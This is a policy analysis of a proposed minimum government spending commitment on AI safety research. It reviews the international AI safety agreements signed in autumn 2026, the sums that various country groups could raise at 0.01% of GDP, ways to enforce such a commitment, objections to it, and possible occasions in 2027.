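Britain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway look like the most plausible governments to start a minimum spending commitment. The last four signed two international statements on AI safety in late 2026. Britain has the largest known budget for a safety institute and will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. If the minimum were 0.01% of GDP, the five would together owe about $840 million a year. None of them appears to have proposed a minimum, and the agreements governments signed in autumn 2026 deal mainly with standards, testing and supply chains, not research budgets.

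### What governments signed in autumn 2026

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists names from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and China are not on the list, though other leaders could still add their names.

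The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider creating an institution that could verify compliance. They do not promise any money for research. The closest they come is a request that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", but they do not say who would pay for it.

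Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October. In the joint statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) republished, they agree to work on compatible standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on how to evaluate models. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. A joint research budget could support this kind of cooperation, but the statement does not specify an amount of funding.

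The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, after a meeting organised by President Emmanuel Macron of France. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the signatories given by the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, ten AI companies and four other organisations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, which is not on the Canadian list. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting without signing, and the American treasury secretary also attended.

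ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in some detail and mentions no research money. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of results that are safe to publish. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. These commitments are all voluntary, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak.

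Six days later the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to A News, an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

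The declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is mostly about keeping technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands. It provides for five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience". SI stands for super intelligence, the American government's preferred term, though a footnote explains that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. The SI group could take up safety research, but the declaration doesn't require it to or set aside money for the work.

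The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is older than all these agreements. Ten members founded it in 2024, after the Seoul Statement of Intent, and the Paris signatories intend to build on its work. No joint budget or recent membership list was found. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written before the first meeting, says the main economic argument for the network is that institutes can divide up research and avoid duplicating work. CSIS also warned that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money, so members needed to decide what they wanted from it.

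The network would be a good place to agree on what counts as safety research and to compile each country's figures, because its members employ people who can judge the projects. But the institutes do not set national budgets, so their governments would have to commit to the spending elsewhere, with finance ministers involved.

### What each group could raise

The table uses rounded GDP figures in US dollars, including $31 trillion for the United States, $5 trillion for Germany, $4 trillion for Britain and $2.3 trillion for Canada.

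| Group | Combined GDP | 0.01% of GDP, per year | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes, founding members of 2024 | $67tn | $6.7bn | $3.6bn |
| San Francisco Declaration, first ten signatories | $49tn | $4.9bn | $1.8bn |
| Call for Control, 20 countries | $18tn | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |
| Paris Call, six countries | $7.9tn | $0.79bn | $0.79bn |
| UK–Canada partnership | $6.3tn | $0.63bn | $0.63bn |

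The network's total includes the whole EU because the EU is a member. The total for the Call includes only the countries whose own leaders signed, because the Commission's signature does not commit the budgets of EU members that did not sign, such as Italy and Poland.

The United States would contribute 63% of the San Francisco total and 46% of the network's. Yet the Call's signatories could raise $1.8 billion without the United States, about 22 times what Britain planned to spend on its institute each year before October 2026. Adding Britain, France, Japan and South Korea would bring the total to about $3.2 billion, slightly more than the United States alone would owe. Mid-sized countries could therefore fund a serious programme if enough of them joined.

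Much would depend on Germany, which would owe $500 million, more than a quarter of the Call's total. Moldova would owe about $2 million and Kenya about $14 million. These sums would barely change the total, and both countries could reasonably ask for a discount.

A group without a dominant member also has less trouble agreeing on an equal percentage. An equal percentage failed in the earlier example because the two smaller allies preferred to let the large one pay. Suppose instead that five countries of the same size each value their combined research, G, at ln G. An extra unit is worth 1/G to each country and costs 1, so if they act separately they stop when the total reaches 1. The best total for the group is 5. If each pays 1, each gains 1.61 from the extra research, which is more than it pays, so all five are better off, including any that had been paying nothing.

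The five countries still need a way to hold one another to the agreement, because a country that stops paying while the other four continue has a net benefit of 1.39, compared with 0.61 if it pays its share.

### Who could apply pressure?

The United States is NATO's largest spender and could point to its own budget when it pressed other members to spend more. It is badly placed to do the same for AI safety. Most of the leading developers are American, but the country's safety institute had a far smaller budget in 2024, relative to GDP, than Britain later planned. The United States has not signed the Call or the Paris Call, and it relies on voluntary agreements with companies, such as the White House accord of September 2026. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly, in the same week as the Call, that his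 country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, and the company took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The United States could offer its allies access to such models in return for funding safety research, much as it has linked its troops in Europe to defence budgets, but there is no sign that the Trump administration wants to.

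American influence has more often worked against safety policy. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) names the Trump administration's influence as a major reason why allied governments shifted their focus from the risks of AI to its benefits in 2025. The administration had threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, so leaders trying to calm relations with Washington had reason to avoid AI policies it disliked. Kraus adds that this can't be the whole explanation, since France had already turned against regulating general-purpose models in 2023, when the French company Mistral was raising money.

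The US government would probably object less to a spending minimum than to regulation, because a minimum costs American companies nothing and pays people to find faults in their products. The San Francisco Declaration also shows that this administration will sign a joint text on security. If mid-sized countries presented a minimum as a security measure, the United States might tolerate it, or even join later.

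Until then, they would have to press one another. The record of aid reviews and the EU's research target suggests that published figures and polite criticism won't achieve much by themselves. Britain could press hardest, because it spends more of its GDP on a safety institute than any ally with a comparable published figure. But it abandoned the aid target after meeting it for eight years. Norway, which still gives more than 1% of its national income in aid, would be a more convincing critic of governments that fall behind.

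Criticism would be more effective if members could also withhold something. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. A group with a spending minimum could similarly share unpublished test results and give its members a say in which models to test first. A government that spent less than the minimum could lose its say. Cutting it off from the results would be a stronger penalty but a less credible one, because an ally that misses a warning about a dangerous model can put the others at risk.

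### What mid-sized countries gain by acting first

The promise developers made in Paris is most useful to governments that have skilled testers, because a country with none has to rely on someone else's report. At 0.01% of GDP, Finland would have about $31 million a year and Norway about $50 million, which would pay for a small team with a few specialities but not for an equivalent of the British institute. They would do better to divide the tests between them, as CSIS recommended for the network.

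Early members would also write the accounting rules. They could agree on a baseline before signing, which Mission Innovation's members failed to do. Five governments could settle on a definition of AI safety research in months and test it on their own budgets. A larger group would take longer, and a member with a big defence research budget would have reason to ask for a looser definition.

For small countries, the alternative is to depend on decisions made elsewhere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supports the Call because the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A country of six million people can contribute more to that cooperation by funding research than by signing the Call.

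The main drawback of going first is that others could free ride, including the American companies whose models cause much of the concern. Norwegian voters might well prefer a levy on those companies.

### Why a government might refuse

Some governments think they have more to lose from adopting AI too slowly. Kraus points out that the G7 countries' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". In it, they promised to help small businesses use AI and to plan for meeting its energy demand. This is a sensible priority for a country with weak growth, since higher productivity would help pay for hospitals and defence as well as research. The security incidents of summer 2026 have weakened the argument that safety can wait, but these countries still need growth.

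Other critics prefer regulation. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected to the Paris Call because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that agreements like the Call will fail without regulators to follow them up.

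This is a strong objection to spending on research alone. Research can show a company how to fix a dangerous model, but a fine gives it a direct reason to do so. Regulators would still need reliable tests to show that a model was dangerous, so the two policies support each other. But a small country with money for only 50 new officials could reasonably decide that enforcement was more urgent. Most of those officials' salaries would not count towards the minimum under the definition proposed earlier.

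The June cut-off strengthened the case for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a country controls itself. Macron responded by promising more money for France's AI industry as insurance against a breakdown in international cooperation. Canada has gone further, announcing a C$1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere, more than ten times the C$150 million it is putting into the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the investment in Cohere may earn its money back. Still, a minimum of 0.01% of GDP would require Canada to spend roughly C$320 million every year, so even spending all C$150 million in one year would cover less than half of that year's minimum.

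Supporters of sovereign AI can fairly add that researchers need models to study. If Washington can withdraw access overnight, it could interrupt the work of an allied institute that depends on American models. Part of a safety budget might therefore be well spent on computing and on open models, which anyone can download and researchers can examine internally without permission.

Finance officials worry instead that a fixed minimum makes it harder for them to move money when risks change, and in this field risks change quickly. The network's joint pledge of November 2024 was for research on synthetic content. Two years later, the Paris signatories gave priority to cyberattacks, to nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and to losing control of AI systems. A government locked into a five-year quota for synthetic content would have been spending its money on the wrong risk.

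Allies could avoid that problem by fixing the total and letting each government choose among the kinds of research that count. Japan might accept this more readily than detailed joint priorities. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. However the commitment is worded, a fixed total would still stop officials from moving the money to respond to a pandemic or a flood, but this disadvantage is small at 0.002% of GDP.

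### Occasions in 2027

Britain's G20 presidency is the most obvious opportunity. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to make AI central to it, and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise at the Paris meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain could strengthen its position by leading mid-sized countries on AI security, and notes that Britain was conspicuously absent from the Call.

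The G20 is too broad for an allied commitment. Its members include China and Russia, and its joint statements normally need every member's agreement, so the United States could block any language about spending. A smaller group could announce a minimum alongside the summit, as Mission Innovation's members did at the 2015 climate conference. The G7 would be a more natural forum, but the United States is due to host it in 2027 under the usual rotation.

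Canada offers another route. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. These talks have mostly been about regulation, but the ministers could ask their institutes to draft a common definition of safety research before the G20 leaders meet. The San Francisco working groups may also be worth approaching, because they include the United States and Japan.

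The five governments could start without much new money. At 0.002% of GDP, they would together owe about $168 million a year. Britain's share is roughly what it had already planned to spend on its institute. Canada would owe about C$63 million. Spreading the C$150 million for Bengio's work over three years would cover most of that, although money Canada had already promised would not count as additional spending. The Netherlands would owe about $26 million, Norway $10 million and Finland $6 million.
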